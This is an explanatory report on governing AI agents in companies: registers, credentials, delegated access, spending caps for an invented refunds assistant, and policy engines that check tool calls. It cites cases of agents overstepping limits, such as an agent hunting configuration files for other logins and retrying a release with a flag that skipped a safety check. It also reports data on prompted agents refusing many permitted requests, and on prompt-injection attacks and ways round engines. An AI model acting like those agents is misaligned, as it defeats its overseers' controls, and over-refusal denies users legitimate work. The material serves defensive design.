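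The register should record each agent's purpose, owner, provider, tools, data, limits and expiry date, and how to switch it off. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system to prevent "agent sprawl", the spread of agents that nobody manages. A register is much more useful when services enforce it. According to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a software vendor's summary, the US National Security Agency advises denying access to any agent identity outside a trusted registry.

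Few companies seem to have such a register. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, to survey 285 IT and security professionals. Strata reports that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time register, and 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments. In a later survey for Token Security, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access.

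All three sponsors sell products that address the problem they measured. The 82% figure also counts a company with one forgotten experiment the same as a company with hundreds of stray agents. But the surveys asked different questions and all point in the same direction, so it is reasonable to believe that incomplete registers are common, even without relying on any one percentage.

### A named owner

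IMDA suggests tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is better than a department, which leaves it unclear whom to call at night, or a supervising agent, which can't be held accountable. The register should also name a deputy. If the owner leaves the company, the agent's permissions should lapse until someone else takes responsibility for them.

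An agent's owner can share the work with others. In an IMDA case study, PwC Singapore divided responsibility for a system of agents that drafts internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A risk team advises on access rights, the team that built the system watches for model changes, and the staff who use the drafts check them.

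The head of refunds is the natural owner of the refunds assistant, since an engineer can't judge whether a 50-euro limit makes commercial sense. Finance would set the spending caps and the security team would issue the credentials, but this division works only if the owner has the final word. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes fragmented ownership of agents' access at the organisations in another Cloud Security Alliance survey. Aembit, another identity company, commissioned that survey, which questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026.

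### Credentials of its own

A credential is something a program presents to gain access to a service, such as a password or a digital key. The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it use an existing one, usually an employee's login.

Suppose the invented retailer gives its assistant the login of Maria, a refunds clerk. Maria can change bank details and release refunds of up to 500 euros, so the assistant can too, even if its instructions forbid it. The payment log also records the assistant's actions under Maria's name. If a refund goes to a fraudster, the retailer cannot tell whether Maria, the assistant or someone with a stolen password released it, and cannot disprove Maria's account if she blames the assistant. The retailer also cannot revoke the assistant's access without locking Maria out.

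*Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same case. It extends the warning to agents that run on an employee's computer under that person's account, a common arrangement for programming. It also points out that an agent may request a password through a legitimate channel for asking its user questions. The MCP specification warns against using the protocol's own question feature to request sensitive information.

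Borrowed and shared accounts are common. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations in the Aembit survey used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said agents sometimes ran under a person's identity. The survey's best-known figure is the 68% who, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, "can't clearly distinguish" agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break gives the answer as "cannot very clearly distinguish", so the 68% could include respondents who can tell the two apart fairly well.

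Giving each agent its own credential avoids this confusion, but credentials differ in what they prove. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares several types. The table combines the paper's analysis with NIST's comments on static keys.

| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key, a fixed code for using a service | The sender has the key | Who the sender is, and whether someone stole the key |
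| Identity assertion, from a login standard such as OpenID Connect | Which person logged in | Whether the agent may take this action for them |
| Workload identity, from a framework such as SPIFFE | Which running program is asking | Whom the program is acting for |
| Delegated access token, from OAuth | Someone granted a certain kind of access | Whether this action serves the task |
| Proof-of-possession token | The same, and the sender also controls a matching secret key | Whether the model chose this action for an authorised purpose |

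Workload identity, delegated access and proof of possession are not enough on their own, so the paper recommends combining all three with a record of the task's limits and of each handover.

Customers' own agents are harder to deal with. If a customer gives their agent the password to their account, the retailer sees an ordinary login. NIST says the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at ways to issue agents their own credentials linked to a user's identity, but that the work is at an early stage.

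### How delegated authority works

An agent that acts for someone should have no more power than that person, and no more than its own role requires. It may therefore take only actions that both it and the person are permitted to take. Suppose Anna, a customer of the invented retailer, may view her own orders and change her own address, and the assistant may view any customer's orders but change nothing. While it serves Anna, it may view her orders and do nothing else.

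If the retailer checked only the assistant's rights, Anna could ask for a neighbour's order and get it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because it uses its own wide access on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies this decades-old idea to agents.

Refunds complicate the rule because Anna may request one, but the authority to pay it comes from the retailer. The assistant therefore reads orders on Anna's behalf but drafts or pays refunds in its own role, within limits its owner has set. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts. It also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the head of refunds may approve at most 500 euros, the assistant's limit cannot be higher.

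Companies usually put such rules into practice with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. For Anna's request, it could work like this:

1. Anna logs in, which tells the retailer's authorisation server (the software that issues access tokens) who she is.
2. The assistant's software presents the assistant's own credential and asks for access to Anna's orders.
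3. The server checks that the assistant may have such access and issues a token, a signed digital pass. The token names Anna, the assistant, the kind of access ("read orders"), the one service that should accept it and an expiry time ten minutes away.
4. The assistant's software attaches the token to the tool call. The model never sees the token, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal it.
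5. The order database checks the token and returns only Anna's orders.

The last step is easy to get wrong. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope, the part of the token that states the kind of access, limits what the application may do but does not define the user's own rights. For example, the scope "read orders" does not specify whose orders. Unless the database has its own rule for that, a valid token can expose every customer's orders.

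Naming both Anna and the assistant requires an extension, OAuth Token Exchange, which issues a new token that records who delegated to whom. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that companies that use unmodified OAuth for agents end up with a bad arrangement, in which the agent either impersonates the person by reusing their token or gets a broad static key.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A ten-minute expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Stopping an agent includes revoking its tokens before they expire. A stolen proof-of-possession token is less useful because the thief would also need the secret key.

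MCP builds on OAuth. Its July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the agent's software to state which server it wants a token for, and requires each server to check that the token was meant for it. This should stop a parcel-tracking server from accepting a token intended for payments. But the November 2025 specification, *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), made authorisation itself optional. The retailer should therefore test whether each MCP server it connects rejects requests whose token is missing, expired or meant for another server.

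### The narrowest access that works

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need to search the web. As with approval rules, IMDA prefers limits that don't depend on the model's instructions.

It is hard to know in advance which permissions an agent's task will require. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable". The retailer can start the assistant with almost no permissions, run it on recorded claims with payments disconnected, see which calls fail for lack of permission, and grant only the permissions that the head of refunds considers necessary. Every few months, it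 can remove permissions that the assistant has not used.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 74% of respondents to the Aembit survey agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary. More than half said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

Narrow permissions don't help much if an agent can find broader credentials. The Anthropic agent searched configuration files for other logins after its own failed. *AI Identity* describes a safer arrangement in which a vault, a separate store for secrets, keeps the real credentials and gives callers only references to them, so an agent that copies a reference doesn't get the password.

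Agents from outside vendors need limits too. In another of IMDA's case studies, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents built into a vendor's product to that product by default. This preserves most of their usefulness and avoids combinations of systems that no vendor has thoroughly tested.

Access should also expire. A token might last ten minutes, and the assistant's entry in the register might last 90 days unless the owner renews it. Otherwise, agents remain after the projects that created them end. In the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

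### Caps for the refunds assistant

OAuth scopes traditionally describe kinds of action, such as "pay refunds", and not amounts. The payment service has to enforce spending caps itself, or use a newer extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more detailed grants. For the invented assistant, the permissions at each stage might be:

| Stage | May read | May do | Cap per refund | Cap per 24 hours | Largest refund loss in 24 hours |
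|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Refund policy | Reply | None possible | None possible | 0 |
| 2. Looks up orders | Also the logged-in customer's orders | Reply | None possible | None possible | 0 |
| 3. Drafts refunds | Same | Also draft refunds for staff to release | €500 | €75,000 in drafts | €75,000, if staff release every draft |
| 4. Consults the fraud agent | Also the fraud agent's reply on this claim | Also send it the order number and amount | €500 | €75,000 in drafts | €75,000, if staff release every draft |
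| 5. Pays refunds | Same | Also pay small refunds without approval | €50 paid, €500 drafted | €25,000 paid, €50,000 drafted | €25,000 with no staff involvement, €75,000 if staff also release every draft |

The daily caps are based on the retailer's normal business. It pays 5,000 small refunds a week, averaging 25 euros each, or about 17,900 euros a day. A cap of 25,000 euros is about 40% above that, which leaves room for busy days. The caps on drafts leave the same margin.

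At the last stage, the worst case is that every payment is fraudulent and as large as possible. The assistant could then make 500 payments of 50 euros before the daily cap stopped it, for a loss of 25,000 euros. At one payment a second, that would take just over eight minutes. If the retailer also allowed no more than 100 payments in any 60 minutes, the same loss would take at least four hours, giving someone a chance to notice.

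These figures hold only if the payment service counts correctly. If the count restarts at midnight, an attack that begins late in the evening can take 50,000 euros overnight, so the cap should cover any 24-hour period. Simultaneous payments can also exceed the cap. If 20 copies of the assistant each check the total when 50 euros remain, and each then pays 50, they exceed it by 950 euros. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the amount before the payment, in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.

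Someone might also split a 400-euro claim into eight refunds of 50 euros. The payment service should therefore refund no more than the customer paid for an order, and only to the original payment method. Once the assistant reaches its daily cap, the service should send further claims to staff. Rejecting them would let anyone block honest customers' refunds by submitting enough false claims.

This kind of cap protects against disaster but not against ordinary mistakes. The retailer was willing to lose 500 euros a week to wrong refunds, but the assistant could lose 50 times as much in one day without breaching its cap. If nobody noticed for a week, the loss could reach 175,000 euros. Lowering the cap enough to catch routine errors would also stop most legitimate refunds. The table also covers only financial losses, and a spending cap cannot limit the harm done if an assistant discloses a customer's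 address at the second stage.

### Isolating code

An agent that can write and run programs can get around a carefully chosen list of tools, as the agent that wrote its own email program did. Such an agent should run its code in a sandbox, an environment separated from the rest of the company's systems. NIST recommends this for agents on employees' own computers, and IMDA recommends limiting network and data access for high-risk tasks such as running code.

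The refunds assistant doesn't need to run code. If it has to work out a partial refund, the retailer can give it a calculator. But the retailer might have another agent that analyses returns data with programs it writes itself. That agent's sandbox should contain a copy of the relevant data, with names removed, and no passwords or keys. It should have time and memory limits and no internet connection, and the retailer should delete the sandbox after each run. A program in this sandbox could try to send email, but it couldn't reach a mail server.

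The sandbox confines the code that runs inside it, but not what the agent produces for use elsewhere. If an employee runs the agent's finished program on an ordinary computer, that program has whatever access the employee has.

### Who may see what an agent retrieves

An agent's search tool can expose confidential information even if it cannot change anything. Many companies let such tools read everything because retrieval can look safer than the agent's other work. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to the model, which uses them in its answer. If the software built that store with an administrator's access, a junior employee who asks about pay may receive an accurate summary of the directors' salaries without anyone having broken into the system.

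When an agent searches documents for someone, the software must check that person's permissions, rather than the agent's, before any passage reaches the model. The company can store each document's access list with its passages and search only those the person may open. Because access lists change, the software should also check the original document's current permissions before it uses a passage.

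Permission to read a whole record may also be too broad. Anna may see her order, but perhaps not a clerk's note beside it that reads "possible serial returner". The retailer should give the assistant a view of the order without the note. Similarly, facts the assistant remembers from serving Anna should not turn up in its conversations with other people. If several people share a conversation with an agent, it should retrieve only what all of them may see.

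Answers that combine records are harder still. A shop employee may be entitled to open any single order, but an agent that summarises five years of one customer's purchases could reveal a pregnancy or an illness. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of aggregated data and whether the agent's user may see the combined answer. They offer no solution, and their proposed project excludes retrieval-augmented generation. The safest course for now is to limit how many records one request can combine and to require a separate permission for broad summaries about a person.

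This is already a practical matter for many companies. In the Aembit survey reported by Help Net Security, 52% of organisations had deployed agents for data retrieval and research.

### Standards still in draft

A company that sets up agent identities now will have to build on standards that are still changing. In January, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, could work for agents inside companies. The NCCoE left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

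*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. The guidelines are useful for agents, though not specific to them. In October, NIST continued its series on agents with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. But the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a potential project and invites comments, and NIST has not yet produced the practice guide it planned.

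Other bodies are working on competing designs. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent proposals for agent authorisation, both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation. A third effort, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, deals with identity management for AI.

None of this is a good reason to wait, because separate identities, short-lived tokens and narrow access already work with established standards, and NIST recommends starting with them. The retailer should keep its register and rules independent of any one vendor's format, so it can change protocols later without having to decide again who may do what.

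### Harm within permissions

Even perfectly enforced permissions only block types of action. The assistant is allowed to pay refunds of up to 50 euros, so it could pay 40 euros to a customer who returned an empty box. *Beyond OAuth* points out that an agent can stay within its access rights without doing what its user asked, and proposes authorising each specific task instead of each type of operation. That would keep the agent closer to what its user asked, but someone could still authorise the refund for the empty box by mistake.

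Permissions also apply to each action separately, so an agent allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records by email. The retailer could withdraw one permission if the agent can do its job without it. If the agent needs both, something has to check each email against what the agent has already read.

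## Checking each action before it runs

A policy engine can make that comparison because it receives each tool call before the call runs, and its rules can depend on everything the agent has done so far in the run.

### How a policy engine works

Suppose the invented refunds assistant proposes to pay a customer 40 euros. The engine handles the proposal in four steps:

1. The software that normally executes tool calls passes this one to the engine and waits for an answer.
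2. The engine gathers the execution path so far, such as which records the assistant has read and whether the fraud check finished. It adds facts from outside the run, for example that somebody changed this customer's password an hour ago.
3. It tests the proposed payment against every rule that applies.
4. It allows the payment, modifies it, asks a person or blocks it, and records the decision along with the facts behind it.

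Modifying a payment might mean turning it into a draft for staff to release. If the engine blocks a call, it should give the model a reason. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes an engine, ContrAgent, whose refusals name the missing step, so an agent that tries to issue a refund too early learns that it must check the policy first. The reason should be brief, though, because a message that mentions a 50-euro limit also helps a fraudster, who can then ask for 49.

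Rules need a format that people can read and software can apply. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) builds each rule from three parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In its example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

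How a system treats calls that match no rule matters as much as the rules themselves. AgentSpec allows these calls, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any call that no rule allows. Blocking by default is much safer for payments, because forgetting a rule then leads to a complaint instead of a loss, but it would be tiresome for a research agent with hundreds of harmless tools.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the engine keep a short running summary so that it doesn't have to reread the whole run at every step. The summary would include entries such as the number of steps, the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything. Rules that concern only the agent itself can run once, before the task starts. One such rule compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's instructions and tools with the fingerprint in the register to check whether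 anyone has changed them.

These checks work only if every tool call has to pass through the engine. Progent has a proxy version that a user can place in front of a finished product without changing its code, but that version can't intercept calls to tools built into the product. An agent that runs its own code may find other ways around the engine. The engine's owner should try to bypass it before relying on it.

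### Before the action or after it

An engine can prevent harm only if it receives each call before the call runs. If it receives only a log afterwards, it can still detect harm and alert someone, but an action such as a payment will already have gone through. Kaptein and colleagues treat later checking as a fallback for companies that don't control the software their agent runs on, such as those renting an agent that supplies only logs.

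This distinction is older than language models. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on groups of software agents, which separated regimentation (blocking a forbidden action) from sanctioning (penalising it afterwards). Sanctions can deter people and companies, but a fine would not deter a refunds assistant.

A system may be much better at detecting violations than at preventing them. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) presents a governance framework from researchers at Barclays that tracks how far each agent has got through a forbidden sequence of events. In their tests, the framework detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts. One of their example rules shows how this gap can arise. When an agent calls for a bank transfer, the rule waits up to 60 seconds for a manager's approval and reports a violation if none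 arrives. Unless the system also holds the transfer during that time, the payment goes through before the violation is reported.

Some rules can't be enforced before an action runs. The engine can enforce "Never pay before the fraud check" by blocking the payment, but "Always send a confirmation after paying" is harder to enforce because the agent can still comply at any time until the run ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unmet obligations at the end of a session and records a failure if it still doesn't act. It is often better to rewrite the obligation as a prohibition. For example, the retailer could forbid the assistant to close a case until it has sent the confirmation.

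An action that was safe when it started can also become unsafe while under way. Qin and colleagues tested this with robots in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that checked actions beforehand did equally well, but only their system kept checking during execution. When conditions changed partway through, it cut how often the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. A single refund is over too quickly for this to matter, but if the assistant sends 3,000 emails in one batch, the engine should check the batch at intervals as well as at the start.

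### A formal model

Kaptein and colleagues give a general definition of a rule, which covers most of the controls described so far. They write each rule as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, plus registered details such as its purpose and owner. P is the path so far, and s\* is the proposed action with its inputs. Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, which the engine needs for rules it can't check from one agent's path alone, such as a barrier between two departments. The score is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always produce the same score, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

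Several rules may apply to one action, and the engine combines their scores into a single number:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

If π is the chance that an action breaks one rule, 1 − π is the chance that it complies with that rule. Multiplying these compliance chances for all the rules (∏ means "multiply together") gives the chance that the action complies with every one, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that it breaks at least one. Suppose the retailer's assistant proposes a refund to a customer whose bank details changed yesterday, and the chance that this breaks one rule is 0.6. It is also the customer's third refund this month, and the chance that this breaks another rule is 0.4. The chances of complying are therefore 0.4 and 0.6, and the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. If the retailer allows actions that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.8 and sends the rest to staff,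 a clerk will review this refund.

An engine that blocked every action would prevent all violations, but the agents would complete no work. The model therefore has the organisation maximise the expected value of its agents' completed work while keeping expected violations within a risk budget, B. The expected number of violations is calculated from each task's score at its final step. If B is 0.1, the organisation tolerates up to 0.1 expected rule-breaking tasks finishing at any moment.

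Ordinary access control is a special case of this model. It scores an action 0 if its type is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, ignoring the path P, the action's inputs and the shared record. It therefore misses a permitted read followed by a permitted email, which only a rule that uses P can catch.

Prompting doesn't check actions before they run. An instruction such as "never email customer data without approval" makes the model less likely to propose such an email, but doesn't block the email if the model proposes it anyway. Kaptein and colleagues make a similar point about engines that an agent can choose whether to consult. They count a rule as enforced only if every action must pass through the engine before it runs.

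### Problems with the model

The formula for v is correct only if the rules are independent, meaning that breaking one makes it neither more nor less likely that the action breaks another. Rules about fraud are rarely independent. In the example, a thief who changes the bank details will probably also claim several refunds. The true chance of breaking at least one rule would be 0.6 if every action that broke the rule scoring 0.4 also broke the one scoring 0.6, and 1 if no action could break both. The scores alone aren't enough to determine where in that range the true chance lies.

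Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the same assumption for pairs of agents working in sequence. In a preregistered experiment with 18,000 tasks, two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Multiplying the probabilities can therefore make a backup agent look much more reliable than it is. With overlapping rules, the error goes the other way, so the formula overestimates the risk and blocks honest customers' refunds. Bhardwaj and colleagues also consider bounds that assume nothing about dependence, like the range from 0.6 to 1 above, and find that they are often too wide to be useful.

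The combined score becomes more exaggerated as rules are added. If 20 rules each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, even though every individual score is low. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest testing new rules without enforcing them.

Some of the scores aren't probabilities. One of the paper's example rules applies when an agent sends data outside the organisation. It divides the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data the agent has read by the highest level on the scale. If an agent has read data at level 3 of 5 and then sends an external email, the email scores 0.6. If the company adds a sixth level for board papers, the same email scores 0.5, although it is no safer. Another example rule raises the score steadily as a run gets longer. These scores are reasonable warning signs, but multiplying them together does not produce a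 probability, and a risk budget based on them does not limit the number of violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their engine uses the scores as indications of severity. To calibrate them, a company would need a large set of past actions that people had labelled as violations or not, and would have to check, for example, that about 60% of the actions scoring 0.6 were violations.

Counting only the final step can also miss harm that occurred or include harm that didn't. Suppose the engine lets an agent email confidential data at its fourth step, and the agent ends the task by saving a harmless file at its fifth. The rule on outgoing data gives the email a high score but gives the file zero, because saving a file sends nothing outside. The task then goes into the budget as clean. When the engine instead blocks an action and ends the task, the task keeps the blocked action's score,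 so the budget includes harm that the engine prevented. A better measure would count each action that ran, at the time it ran.

The model also assumes that agents don't plan ways to bypass the engine. Kaptein and colleagues call this assumption reasonable for current agents but fragile. Even without a long-term plan, an agent may look for another way to proceed when something blocks it, as the Anthropic agent did when it retried a software release with an option that skipped the safety check.

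Most of these difficulties disappear if every rule returns either 0 or 1. The combined score is then 1 whenever an action breaks any rule, whether or not the rules overlap, and the scores need no calibration. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules in practice to work this way. The most useful part of their model is the list of inputs, because it shows whoever writes a rule which facts the engine must have. No experiments support the risk budget, so it remains an aspiration. At least two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine the paper uses as an illustration.

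### What working systems have achieved

Other researchers have built engines and measured them. Xiao and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, testing four arrangements on the same customer-service tasks. The tasks came from SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a written procedure and a set of requests, some permitted by the procedure and some forbidden. They covered seven fields, including banking, hotels and online shopping, with 40 tasks in each. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

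| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent's fixed rules | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the procedure in the prompt worked better than its reputation suggests, but it made the agent so cautious that it refused many legitimate requests, especially when the procedure was long. The agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints. Prompting also depended heavily on the model. With a smaller version of Gemini, it blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while the fixed rules still blocked 98%. This is strong evidence that a company should not rely on prompting to enforce its rules, especially if its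 provider may replace the model.

ContrAgent's result is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the researchers compiled its rules from the same written procedures that define which tasks are forbidden. The test therefore shows that software can apply a complete set of rules accurately, but a retailer's main difficulty is that nobody has written down everything the assistant shouldn't do. The second model's 24% comes from one particular design, and a stronger judge would probably refuse less. All three authors are at the University of California, Berkeley, or Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

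Results for the other systems come from different tests, so the figures below can't rank them.

| System | Test | Harm prevented | Useful work lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household tasks for a robot | Hazardous tasks carried out fell from as many as 79% in one category to 0% in all ten | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | About 1 millisecond per check |
| MI9 | 1,033 synthetic scenarios | 57.8% of attempts blocked | Not measured | No headline figure |
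| Progent | Prompt injection on AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little or none | Extra model calls to write and update rules |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 200 scenarios, 1,980 sessions | 88–100% compliance with strict rules | No headline figure | Under 10 milliseconds per action |

AgentSpec also tested its rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using instructions designed to elicit 25 kinds of risky program. The paper reports that the rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs, but by its own counts they flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share passes 90% only if two categories are excluded, in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended fault. A person who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless, or about one in six. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test doesn't show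 how often the rules would interrupt a programmer's normal work. The robot test does include safe tasks, and the rules prevented the robot from completing about one in 14 of those it would otherwise have completed.

MI9's evidence is the weakest. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios and the logs, and another Gemini model judged the results, so the test may contain only the kinds of violation that such models tend to generate. The reported false positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of detections that were wrong, not the share of harmless actions that set off the alarm. The two can differ widely. For example, the retailer's hypothetical check blocked only 1% of harmless actions, but 87% of the actions it blocked were harmless.

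The right rules depend on the task, a problem that Progent addresses and the others mostly leave to people. For example, an agent has reason to send email when it is replying to a customer, but not when it is summarising email. Progent has a language model write the rules for each task and update them as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove logical relations between sets of conditions, then checks whether each update would permit anything new. Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow what the agent may do, but someone has to approve any that add permissions. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo added permissions.

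Shi and colleagues tested Progent with every such request approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded only 1.0% of the time, and on a second benchmark, ASB, their success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person with good security awareness reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, which a human reviewer might also have missed.

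*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on three grounds. Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, it doesn't cover attacks on what an agent writes to its user, and updates based on hostile text might loosen the limits. The solver deals with the last objection if a careful person has to approve any loosening, but the other two still stand.

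*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers within a set number of steps. The distinction is sensible because an agent can correct a rude message after sending it, but a payment to a thief needs to be blocked. Across seven models, agents kept to the hard rules 88–100% of the time, and 88% is low for rules they must never break. Recovery from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100% depending on the model. Bhardwaj also reports that agents with contracts detected five to seven soft violations per session that agents without them missed, but this is expected because agents without contracts had no rules to check their actions against.

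Checking actions against fixed rules added little delay in every test that measured it. A check that takes a few milliseconds is negligible when the model takes seconds to produce its next step, so speed isn't a good reason to leave payments unchecked. The larger burdens are writing the rules and dealing with the legitimate actions they block. Most of the experiments used models that providers have since replaced. Newer models may resist more attacks on their own, as some already did in Progent's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 let through only 6.8% of attacks without any defence, and 0.5% with Progent.

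### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, no matter how a customer argues, but it can use only facts that software can read. The refund for an empty box passes every rule because the order exists, the amount is correct and the payment is within the limit. The only clue that something is wrong may be a sentence in the customer's message that doesn't match the photograph.

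ContrAgent's failures show the same limit. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded AgentDojo runs in which attackers had planted instructions. Their rules blocked an action if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and wasn't one of the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. It might have given the user a false answer instead. In the rest, the malicious call used ordinary values that looked legitimate. The 5.3% figure is optimistic for a company with real customers, because the researchers took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's record of what each task should do.

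Language models can judge meaning, so they do better on some of these cases. On R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agents behaving safely or unsafely, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model and a memory of earlier cases, did better. Xiao and colleagues say the records their rules missed depend more on meaning than on procedure.

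A model that judges actions may give different answers to the same question, which makes its decisions hard to audit, and text planted in a complaint can influence the judge as well as the agent. Adding a second judge may not help much. If two judges each miss 25% of harmful refunds and their misses are independent, together they miss about 6%. But if the judges were copies of the same model, and their misses overlapped as much as the paired agents' failures did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, together they would miss about 24%, almost as many as one judge alone.

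IMDA is right to prefer structural controls, which hold whatever the model decides, for any rule that software can evaluate, and the SOPBench results support this. Those controls don't help with the empty box. The retailer can combine the two approaches by applying fixed rules first and having a model examine only the refunds that pass. The model may send a suspicious refund to staff, but it may not approve one that the rules have stopped. An attacker who deceives the model then gains nothing beyond what the fixed rules already allowed. Using a model to approve actions in place of a person is riskier.

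A language model can also help write the fixed rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for AgentSpec, and on unseen cases these caught 87% of the risky code. Given examples of sensitive files, the model wrote rules that protected those files but missed similar ones. Asked to prevent dangerous pouring, it banned all pouring, which would also block watering houseplants. For self-driving cars, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while rules written by people did so in all eight. ContrAgent translates each model-written rule back into plain language so that a person can check it. The head of refunds should read those translations, because a programmer may not notice that a rule forbids something customers are entitled to.

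### Three rules for the refunds assistant

The payment service already enforces the invented assistant's spending caps. The policy engine can concentrate on harm that depends on what happened earlier, and these three rules would be a reasonable start:

| Proposed action | Condition the engine checks | What happens if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Send an email | The address belongs to the customer in this conversation, and the assistant has read no other customer's record during the run | The engine blocks the email and alerts the assistant's owner |
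| Pay a refund | Nobody has changed the account's password, email address or bank details in the past 72 hours | The engine turns the payment into a draft for staff |
| Pay a refund | The fraud agent has completed a check on this order and this amount during the run, and found no problem | The engine sends the claim to staff |

The condition on emails should rarely fail, because the database already limits the assistant to the customer it is serving. If it does fail, another control has probably broken, so the owner gets an alert. The rule covers only email. The assistant's chat replies are not tool calls, so the retailer must either send them through the engine too or rely on the database to keep other customers' data out of the conversation.

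The rule about account changes is meant to catch a thief with a stolen password. The assistant can't change bank details, but the customer, or someone posing as the customer, can change them on the website or by telephone. The engine therefore needs a record of changes from every channel as well as the assistant's own path. The rule will also catch honest customers who have just switched banks. If 2% of the retailer's 5,000 small weekly refunds follow a recent change, staff will receive 100 extra drafts a week, which will take them less than two hours at a minute each.

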